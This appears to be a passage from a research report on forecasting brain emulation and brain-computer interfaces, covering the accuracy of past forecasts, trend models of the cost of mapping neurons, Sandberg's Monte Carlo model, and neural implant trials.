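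The paper became known for another claim, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That claim was based on a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* includes a graph in which predictions by AI researchers, futurists and others look fairly different, but AI Impacts did not redo the full analysis.

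Even after the correction, forecasters favor dates 15 to 25 years away. That range is suspicious because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. If people in a field keep naming a date 20 years ahead as the decades pass, their forecasts are weak evidence of how near the technology is. Readers can check for this pattern in brain-computer interfaces, brain emulation and biological enhancement by comparing forecasts made at different times to see whether the predicted wait gets shorter.

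### How far these records apply to brains and genes

None of these groups of forecasts closely matches the alternative paths. Forecasters in 1988 could learn from many past nuclear tests and border changes, but nobody has emulated a human brain or raised a generation of children selected over many rounds. The military forecasts are more like forecasts of a brain-computer interface, since both concern engineered devices, but military technology does not require a regulator to approve surgery on healthy volunteers.

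The horizons in these studies are also too short for many emulation timelines. The longest is Albright's, at 33 years. In most of the studies, forecasters named one outcome or one date, so the scores can't be used to work out how wide a forecaster's range of dates should have been.

The records suggest that forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon grows, at a rate that depends on the subject. They also suggest that people find it easier to predict that something will exist by a given year than to name the year it arrives. Albright's explanation is a reason to look for a measured trend as well, and there is something like one in the cost of mapping neurons.

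### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters can allow for growing error by giving a range, but people usually make their ranges too narrow. Psychologists have often asked volunteers for a range that they are 90% sure contains a known quantity, such as the length of a river. Typically, far fewer than 90% of these ranges contain the right answer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that forecasters need to allow for more uncertainty.

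Suppose only 60% of a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value. If her errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, she needs to make her intervals nearly twice as wide. An interval of 2045 to 2085 for human brain emulation would become roughly 2026 to 2104. Since hardly anyone expects human brain emulation as early as 2026, most of the extra width should go on the late side.

Not all forecasters are overconfident. The probabilities given by Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters differed from the observed frequencies by only about five percentage points on average, partly because the forecasters correctly gave many events a probability of zero. Laboratory questions about rivers also differ from forecasts about one's own field. But a forecaster with no record of intervals checked against outcomes has little reason to assume she is an exception.

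### A trend with random shocks

Where a technology has a cost record, one can calculate how wide the range should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a simple model. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. On this scale a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the cost changes like this:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + *n*

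Here μ is the trend, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock *n* is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. If *K* is 0.2, the cost typically ends a year about 20% above or below where the trend alone would have put it. The shocks are permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended, so the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

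A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes can take their average as the trend and extend it *t* years ahead. Part of the forecast error comes from future shocks. Each year's shock has variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add, so *t* years of shocks contribute *K*²*t* to the variance of the error.

She will also have the slope slightly wrong, because shocks disturbed the past changes she averaged. The average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. An error in the slope repeats every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The total is:

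variance of the forecast error = *K*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The square root of this is the standard deviation, or typical error. At horizons much shorter than the record, most of the error comes from future shocks and grows with the square root of *t*, so a horizon four times as long doubles it. Once *t* exceeds *m*, error in the estimated slope contributes more, and eventually doubling the horizon doubles the typical error. Extra years of data reduce the slope error but not the error from future shocks. If the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same record, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, relative to her estimate of *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor doubles the expected squared error with five years of data and raises it by about 6% with 38 years.

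The table applies the formula to an invented technology with *K* = 0.2 and 38 years of data.

| Years ahead (*t*) | Future shocks (*t*) | Wrong slope (*t*²/*m*) | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | factor of 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.5 | factor of 3 |
| 38 | 38 | 38 | factor of 6 |
| 68 | 68 | 122 | factor of 16 |

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

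Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only data from before it. They gathered cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could compare errors for steady chemical prices with errors for erratic computing prices.

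The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore rejected the simple version. They matched the errors well by letting each year's shock carry over partly into the next, so that good years tend to follow good years. They chose the strength of this carry-over to fit the errors, but a single value worked at nearly every horizon.

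If squared errors are twice as large as expected, a range that should contain 90% of outcomes contains only about 75%, assuming the errors follow a normal curve. So an objective method can produce overconfident intervals, just as people do. Farmer and Lafond could find and correct the problem because they had thousands of forecasts to check.

The test leaves out 13 products whose costs did not clearly fall, which biases it in favour of progress. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For decades, experts had underestimated its future costs by a factor of about three. A forecaster does not know whether a young technology will get cheaper, as solar panels did, or more expensive, as nuclear power did. Even among the 53 products kept in the test, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

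### A worked example: the cost of mapping a neuron

The formula can show how uncertain a date for an affordable human connectome would be. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a published forecast. It starts from the two costs per neuron given earlier, $16,500 for the roundworm in 1986 and roughly $100 for larval zebrafish in recent work, which is assumed here to date from 2024.

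The cost of mapping a neuron fell by a factor of 165 in 38 years. The natural logarithm of 165 is 5.11, so log cost fell by 0.134 a year, which means the cost itself fell by 12.6% a year. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping them all for $1 billion would mean spending about $0.01 on each. Getting there from $100 requires a further fall by a factor of 10,000, which has a natural logarithm of 9.21. Dividing 9.21 by 0.134 gives between 68 and 69 years, so if the trend continued, the cost would reach $0.01 in about 2092.

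| Yearly fall in log cost | Percentage fall per year | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the historical rate | 23.6% | about 2058 |
| Historical rate | 12.6% | about 2092 |
| Half the historical rate | 6.5% | about 2160 |

The fastest and slowest cases are a century apart. The table does not show how likely each case is, but the formula can be used to calculate this, given a value for *K*. With *K* = 0.2, *m* = 38 and *t* = 68.5, the standard deviation of log cost is 0.2 × √(68.5 + 68.5²/38), or 2.77. If log cost falls by 0.134 a year, this is about 21 years of progress.

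The range around 2092 is lopsided, so "plus or minus 21 years" doesn't describe it accurately. In the forecast, the chance that the cost will be below one cent is about 16% in 2076 and 84% in 2120. Those dates are 16 years before the central date and 28 years after it. The late side is longer because slow progress leaves more time for errors to build up.

*K* is an assumption, since two prices cannot show how much the cost fluctuated between them. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and their fitted line suggests about 0.12 for a technology improving at this rate. But the actual squared errors in their test were twice what the simple formula predicted, equivalent to raising 0.12 to about 0.17. The standard deviation would then be about 17 years instead of 21.

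A bigger problem is that the first and last prices are for different species, a worm and a fish, and the target is for a human. In this model those two prices are enough to estimate the average trend, but only if they are for the same thing. The species matters because it affects the work required. For instance, fruit fly neurons are much finer than those of mice and need more precise imaging, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

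Prices for mammals are less encouraging. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would require $7 billion to $21 billion of human proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of each neuron. That is $100 to $300 per neuron, excluding imaging. If the recent price in the example were $300 instead of $100, the historical fall would be 10% a year and the target date would move from 2092 to about 2120. Changing one of the two data points thus moves the date by almost 30 years, more than a standard deviation.

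The trend may also break. With the original figures, the formula gives only about a 0.2% chance that the cost will reach one cent by 2058, because it assumes the underlying rate of progress stays the same. But Schons believes that new methods of labelling, imaging and tracing could map a mouse brain within about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron, a price the trend would not reach until the mid-2050s. If he is right, the historical rate is a poor guide. Farmer and Lafond had some breaks in trend in their data, but they tested forecasts only 20 years ahead, less than a third of the horizon in this example.

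The example also assigns almost no probability to the target never being reached. The formula assumes that costs keep falling on average, so they will almost certainly reach any target eventually. This excludes a future in which funders lose interest or the method reaches a physical limit at ten cents per neuron. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a future has to account for it separately, which lowers the chance of reaching the target by 2120 from 84% to about 67%. Even at one cent per neuron, the method would provide only a wiring diagram, without the recordings of brain activity that researchers need to turn it into a working model.

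## Brain emulation: unknown requirements and a date set by the last missing part

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs beyond the wiring diagram. The answer determines what researchers have to measure and how powerful a computer they need, so every forecast of the date is uncertain too.

### How much detail an emulation needs

Besides the wiring and a simple rule for when each neuron fires, an emulation may need some or all of the details further down this table, which draws on the review by Zanichelli and colleagues.

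| Detail | What it does in the brain | What researchers can measure now |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Determines which neurons can signal directly to which | All of it in worms and fruit flies |
| Proteins at the connections | Affect how strongly a signal acts on the next neuron | Very little with electron microscopes, more with newer labelling methods |
| Ion channels | Let electric charge through a neuron's membrane, which makes it fire | Only a small subset of the worm's channels |
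| Signalling chemicals | Change how neurons respond, over seconds to hours | A small fraction of the hundreds that exist |
| Glia | Support neurons and may affect their signals | Their importance for emulation is still unclear |
| Rules of learning | Strengthen, weaken, add and remove connections | Little, because most recordings last minutes or hours |

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its connections and their strengths. The respondents did not agree on which features matter or at what scale. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view among 17 of 21 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible future revival. That group is small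 and has a reason to hope that structure is enough, so the neuroscientists' answers are better evidence.

Both surveys asked where memories are stored. An emulation also has to use them, and that could depend on chemicals that store nothing themselves.

The roundworm gives some reason to think that wiring is not enough to emulate a brain. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, points out that scientists know the worm's complete wiring and still cannot emulate its brain, though this may only mean that nobody has found the right way to use the diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as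 expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they are not connected to.

The fruit fly offers some evidence that wiring may be enough. Shiu's model used very simple neurons and still predicted which ones respond to sugar. However, Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. The model therefore shows that wiring can predict much of what a few circuits do, but leaves open whether it would be enough to reproduce flight, learning and courtship as well.

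Experiments on small animals could settle part of this. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. A team could then build a model that included all of the data, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see whether the predictions got worse. The results might not carry over to people, though. For example, only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire the sharp electrical spikes that most human neurons use.

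### What researchers have recorded, mapped and modelled

To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a model that combines the two. The table shows how far they have got in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed.

| Species | Neurons | Recorded at once | Mapped | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About half | About ten complete connectomes | Particular behaviours, such as zigzag crawling |
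| Larval zebrafish | Over 70,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Single circuits, such as those controlling the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete connectomes of both sexes | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in clinical settings | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Whole brain, with simplified neurons and guessed wiring |

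The figures for recording are less impressive than they look. The usual method makes neurons glow when they are active, and a microscope films them at 1 to 30 frames per second, which is too slow to catch many individual spikes. In one set of worm experiments, each session covered 16 minutes of an animal's two-week life at 1.7 frames per second, which gives about 1,600 readings per neuron.

Maps of larger brains also need a lot of checking by people. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104. They spent over 3.5 hours on each one, and at that rate a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Better software is already reducing this work.

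The great advantage of mapping over recording is that researchers can preserve a dead brain and take years to image it. To record activity, they have to reach neurons deep inside a living animal, where light penetrates poorly and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings per second. That is about 860,000 times the 20 million produced by the largest recordings today, which cover about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second.

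Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to predict the behaviour of human neurons from preserved tissue. Schons also relies on the same inference from structure and molecules to behaviour, and calls it speculative. Forecasters have no record of steady progress on this inference to extrapolate from, as they do for the cost of mapping a neuron.

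### Why data limits the field more than computing speed

A digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. Even a simple one with a few connections has hundreds of these numbers, and researchers have to set them from measurements. Watching the brain is often not enough, because if two neurons always fire together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

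Schons makes a good case that computing speed is not what holds the field back. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, yet nobody has built a good emulation of a worm. The worm's brain is hard to record partly because its head swings fast as it crawls.

Larger models do strain computers, mainly because they have to move so much data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI systems. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The processors spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another. The team had to guess the wiring from a brain scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. More processors might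 have made the model faster but would not have made its wiring more accurate.

### How Sandberg's model produces a date

The best-known attempt to turn these unknowns into a probability curve is Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Anders Sandberg, who had written a roadmap for emulation with Bostrom in 2008, listed what an emulation requires and gave each requirement a range of possible values. His program picked a value at random from every range, worked out the arrival date, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run goes as follows:

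1. *Required detail.* The program picks a level of detail, usually close to the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, which was roughly the consensus at an earlier workshop on emulation. This determines how many operations per second the computer must perform.
2. *Budget.* It picks a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
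3. *Computing.* It fits a curve to past data on computing power per dollar. The curve is S-shaped: it rises quickly and then levels off. Each run uses a different random sample of the data, so the curves differ. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power.
4. *Scanning.* Serious work on scanning starts at a random time within 30 years and typically takes about another ten.
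5. *Neuroscience.* Work on turning the scan into a running model starts at the same time, but its duration is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. *Arrival.* Emulation becomes possible when the last of the three parts is ready.

In symbols, *T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience).

Suppose one run requires 10²⁰ MIPS (million instructions per second) and has a budget of $100 million. It then needs 10¹² MIPS per dollar, which its computing curve reaches in, say, 2058. If scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2050, emulation arrives in 2058, and finishing the scanner ten years sooner would not change that date. A budget of $1 billion would lower the requirement to 10¹¹ MIPS per dollar and bring emulation forward, but no earlier than 2050, when the neuroscience is ready.

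Emulation can't happen until the last part is ready, so it will probably come later than the median date for any one part. If three independent parts each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The parts in Sandberg's model are not fully independent, since scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, but the same effect applies. A forecaster who estimates a date for each part and averages them will usually predict emulation too early.

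Two of the three parts rest largely on guesswork. Sandberg based the scanning time on projects such as the mapping of the human genome, but he doubted that any estimate was possible for neuroscience. Forecasters would need to compare it with similar projects, and he thought they would learn which projects were similar too late for the comparison to help. He described the whole model as in many ways a combination of his own guesses, though it usefully lets readers see and change them.

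### The median, and the runs that never arrive

In the runs that reach emulation, the median date is 2064 and the interquartile range is 2053 to 2080. Only 2.4% of these runs reach it before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of runs that never reach emulation because computing levels off before it becomes cheap enough.

Including those runs lowers every probability by a fifth. The chance of emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%, and the chance by 2080 is 60%. The chance reaches 50% in the early 2070s instead of 2064.

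Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious limit on the probability of emulation. The figure is based on guesses about the brain and computing trends as of 2014, and it covers only one way to fail. The model assumes that researchers can eventually turn a scan into a working emulation. Sandberg did not try to estimate the chance that they can't, for example because no scanner can detect the features that matter. If that chance is 30% and independent of the hardware, the probability of emulation by 2064 drops from 40% to 28%.

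The model also leaves out the cost of energy. In most runs the first emulation uses far more power than a human brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. Allowing for this would probably delay some of the early dates. The model gives the earliest date at which a project could succeed, so emulation will come later if nobody starts one, even if every part is ready.

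### How the computing curve moves the date

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical data and two curve shapes. The last column below shows how many runs never reach emulation. For the older data, the figures in that column are interpolated between the dates he published.

| Computing curve | Median, if it arrives | Interquartile range | Never arrives | Chance by 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
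| S-curve, newer data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 40% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | about 29% |
| Exponential, newer data | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | far below 25% |

The medians are up to 56 years apart, while the interquartile range within each version is only 27 or 28 years. A reader who saw just one version would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Sandberg writes that the alternatives do not drastically change his conclusions. That is fair for his general point that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but the date does change drastically.

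The version that uses the older data has the earliest median, but that median covers only successful runs. Just over half of all its runs fail. The overall chance of emulation therefore levels off at 49%, so this version has no median when failed runs are included.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of Sandberg's model that used the older data. He objected that the S-curve makes the cost of computing fall to a floor within decades and stay there forever. He accepted that physics sets limits and that progress may slow, but he found it very implausible that artificial computers would always cost more than brains, since brains seem far from the best possible design. He also objected that the budget in the model never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing.

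In the exponential version, computing power per dollar rises without limit, so the hardware always becomes good enough eventually and the failures disappear, as Hanson's argument would suggest. But the median moves to 2115, half a century later than with the S-curve, because an exponential curve has a constant growth rate. Fitted to the whole record, it follows the slower long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000, which the S-curve can follow.

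The later date therefore doesn't justify the floor. Someone could reject the floor and also expect the recent, faster rate to continue, which would give an earlier date. Sandberg did not fit such a curve because he thought he could get almost any answer by choosing where the faster period begins. His versions show that forecasters need separate views on how fast computing will improve over the next few decades and on whether that improvement will ever stop.

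None of the versions addresses Hanson's point about the budget. The budget's importance depends on how quickly computing power per dollar grows. If it doubles every two years, a project with ten times as much money can start less than seven years sooner. If it has stopped growing, emulation may be possible only with the larger budget.

### Which part comes last

In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware is the last part to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the older data, neuroscience comes last in 51% and hardware in 32%. He says these shares depend heavily on the model.

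The order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated small animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough for a human brain. Copies would be scarce at first, because the first emulation in the hardware-limited runs costs between $1 million and $1 billion in computing. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem stuck for years and then succeed suddenly. Computers would already be powerful enough to run many copies, which would shorten the gap between the first demonstration and wide use.

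The field currently seems to lack neuroscience and data more than computing power. Computers can easily run 300 simple neurons, about as many as the worm C. elegans has, but researchers still have not emulated it. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors limit large simulations more than processing power does. Sandberg had left storage out of his model because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing was.

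This doesn't refute the 56%, because the part that holds researchers back in 2026 need not be the last to arrive. Which part arrives last also depends on the level of detail required. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10³³, roughly what modelling the brain's proteins would take. The units differ slightly, but the second figure is about 100 trillion times the first. Hardware is unlikely to arrive last if simple neurons are enough, but if proteins must be modelled, it probably will, if it arrives at all.

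The model does not treat recordings of living brains as a separate part. They belong under neuroscience, the part with the widest range and the weakest basis. If the evidence since 2014 makes neuroscience more likely than before to be the last missing part, and hardware less likely, the date depends less on a measured trend and more on a guess. Progress in computing would then make the forecast less certain, even as it brought emulation closer.

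### Two other forecasts and why they differ

Schons offers an earlier date. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He doesn't say how likely these dates are or how likely the small-brain emulation is to succeed.

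In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave the same three to eight years for flies and fish and described human emulation as probably a few decades away. The article adds little independent support, because it reports on the work that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher contributed to. The McGovern Institute reports a more cautious estimate for one of the steps: another 10 to 15 years just to map the mouse brain, which would leave little of the 2030s for turning the map into an emulation.

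The third forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events. In early November 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. In October, the page for another question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), listed the same median, with a range of January 2042 to 2207.

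That range is evidently the interquartile range, because a table for a related question, *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), labels the ends of its range "lower 25%" and "upper 75%". The forecast therefore leaves a 25% chance that emulation comes after 2207 or not at all. Some of that probability may come from people who expect emulation never to happen, because Metaculus lets forecasters put probability beyond the last date on open-ended questions.

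| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Range | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Earliest date a human emulation is possible | 2064 | 2053–2080 (middle half) | Computing becomes cheap enough; researchers can interpret the scan |
| Schons | First convincing emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later | A small brain comes first; tens of billions in funding |
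| Metaculus | Human brain "successfully emulated in full" | 2073 | 2042–2207 (middle half) | None stated |

Metaculus' interquartile range is 165 years wide, six times as wide as Sandberg's. Its forecasters can allow for doubts that Sandberg left out, such as whether emulation is possible and whether anyone will pay for it. The Metaculus median is close to the early-2070s date that Sandberg's main version gives when the failed runs are included, but this agreement means little because it would disappear if Sandberg's model used a different computing curve.

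The crowd forecast also has weaknesses. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, which helps only if people return to update them. The question opened in 2019, has attracted few forecasters, and is scheduled to be settled in 2300.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about AI. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that emulation will produce the first human-level digital intelligence, so most of them presumably expect emulation to come after advanced AI. Sandberg's model does not include advanced AI, and Schons doubts that AI could speed up every step of the work on physical tissue.

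Different budgets explain some of the gap between Sandberg's and Schons's dates. Sandberg's budget covers only computing and stops at $1 billion, while Schons assumes a project costing tens of billions in total. Schons's date is also one that could be met if things go well, whereas Sandberg's median includes runs in which they go badly.

The forecasts may be about different kinds of emulation. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories and personality. He considers copying a specific person a further and more speculative step. Sandberg's model begins with a scan of at least one human brain and aims at a one-to-one model of it, which is closer to copying a person. A generic emulation in the late 2040s might satisfy someone who wants to run thousands of digital researchers, provided it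 could learn the job, but it would not satisfy someone who hopes to be revived.

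## Brain-computer interfaces: from medical device to enhancement

Engineers can build a useful brain-computer interface with far less knowledge of the brain than an emulation requires. When a paralysed woman tries to move a finger, neurons in the motor cortex become active, and software can learn from examples which pattern of activity goes with which movement, without anyone knowing how those neurons store memories. That is why interfaces have already reached patients. But nobody has shown that even an excellent interface would make a healthy person more intelligent, so the timing of this last milestone is the hardest to predict.

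### Devices in people at the end of 2026

The devices now in trials differ mainly in how close their electrodes sit to the neurons. Closer electrodes generally pick up more detailed signals but disturb more tissue.

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | People so far | Best reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex, on 64 threads | 1,024 | Over 30 | Cursor at over 10 bits per second, typing at 40 words per minute, speech at 75 |
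| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | Over 400 | One long-term user | Unscripted speech, including phone calls |
| Precision Layer 7 | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | Over 110 temporary procedures | Recognising spoken words and hand movements |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 in the first version | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Texting, browsing and shopping |
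| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | 36 in trials | Grasping objects with a powered glove |

The totals measure different things. Neuralink's participants keep their implants, and the company gave the figure of "30+" in November 2026, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Precision's film is removed, because its US clearance covers implants of up to 30 days (Precision Neuroscience, 2026).

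NEO has the fewest electrodes of any device in the table, and it is the only one approved for sale as a lasting implant. China registered it in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026). People's Daily reports in *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* that all the trial patients improved their grasp to some degree. But NEO is only for people who can still move their arms a little, and Liberal.gr's *Κίνα* calls this a fairly narrow use compared with implants that let fully paralysed people browse the internet. The date the first lasting implant went on sale is therefore a poor guide to when a fast one will arrive.

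Typing speeds are easier to compare. BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants since 2004, assigned each letter on a keyboard to a finger and a position, such as up or curled. Electrodes detect which movement the participant attempts, and a language model corrects the result. One of two participants typed 22 words (110 characters) per minute and got 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Both used the system at home. Several years earlier, a BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting had reached 90 characters per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink's 40 words per minute would be much faster, but it is the company's own figure.

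Neuralink reported a speech rate of 75 words per minute in October 2026. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the prototype lacks scientific or regulatory validation. Even if the figure holds up, it is below the 78 words per minute that Edward Chang's team at the University of California, San Francisco, published in 2023. Recent progress has been more practical. Chang's participant needed a cable through her skull, while newer implants are wireless. The first long-term user of the Paradromics device, a 68-year-old woman, chose her own words instead of copying sentences set by researchers, according to Paradromics (2026). Neuralink hopes to reach about 140 words per minute, the speed of ordinary conversation, according to Kazinform's *Парализованных людей научили управлять роботами и рисовать силой мысли*.

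### How long the signals last

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024. Within weeks, several threads had slipped out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. The company restored his control by changing the decoding software, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Tesla Mag writes that Neuralink later reported a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

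Arbaugh has since recorded over 9,000 hours of brain activity, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. That is an average of about nine hours a day up to October 2026, so a damaged implant can remain useful for more than two and a half years. A healthy 25-year-old buyer would want an implant that lasts much longer or is easy to replace.

A new version of an implant can set a company back, as happened to Synchron. In an earlier trial, six people used its implant for a year without any serious brain or blood-vessel problems linked to the device, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. In 2026 the company began testing a wireless second version, then paused testing because the lead carrying signals from the implant performed poorly. Synchron says it found no safety problem.

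Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies of these devices are small, sometimes count the same people twice, and have incomplete long-term follow-up. Such evidence can support a trial in people with ALS, who have much to gain, but it is a weak basis for operating on healthy people.

### Musk's predictions and what happened

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, has often predicted dates for steps along this path. The table compares some of his predictions with events up to late November 2026.

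| Made | Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries in about four years | No Neuralink product on sale | Late |
| April 2017 | Usable by people without disabilities in 8 to 10 years | Trials still admit only patients | Open until April 2027, almost certain to be late |
| July 2019 | First human implant by the end of 2020 | January 2024 | Late by three years |
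| August 2024 | Perhaps ten more implants by the end of 2024 | One more | Late |
| January 2025 | 20 to 30 more people in 2025, if all went well | At most 18 more | Late, narrowly |
| December 2025 | High-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026 | Between 9 and 18 more people from late January | Open for another month, but unlikely |
| October 2026 | Output far faster than any speech or typing "in a few years" | 75 words per minute | Open |

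Musk gave the 2017 dates to the blogger Tim Urban, and said that use by healthy people depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. The August 2024 figure also depended on regulators, according to Techyes' *Neuralink implanted in second patient*. Regulatory delays explain some of the misses, but an accurate forecast has to allow for them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* quotes the production target without any such condition. Participant numbers are an imperfect test of whether that target was met, since a factory could make implants faster than surgeons use them.

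Neuralink's projections for investors were also too optimistic. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the company expected to perform 11 operations in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, for a total of 117. About a month before the end of 2026, it had announced just over 30 participants.

The first human implant took about 54 months, three times as long as the roughly 18 months predicted in 2019. If Musk's 2017 prediction of 8 to 10 years were off by the same factor, healthy people would be using implants between 2041 and 2047. But one delay is little evidence for tripling the estimate, and the calculation assumes that healthy people will eventually want the device. They could also start using it without becoming more intelligent. For example, a healthy volunteer who moved a cursor by thought would fulfil the 2017 prediction even if she could move it better with a mouse.

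The newest prediction will be hard to score because "a few years" has no end date. It would be testable if Musk promised, say, 300 words per minute in an independent trial by 2030.

### From a thousand channels to a million

Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate from the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), collected 56 studies from five decades and found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years.

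A common long-range target is to record a million neurons. Suppose today's implants record 1,000, one per channel. Reaching a million would then take a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If the number doubled every 7.4 years, that would take 74 years, until 2100. If it doubled every three years, it would take 30 years, until 2056.

Neuralink has proposed a much faster schedule. In June 2025, it planned for 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and over 25,000 in 2028, more than doubling the number each year. Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’* still lists 1,024 electrodes.

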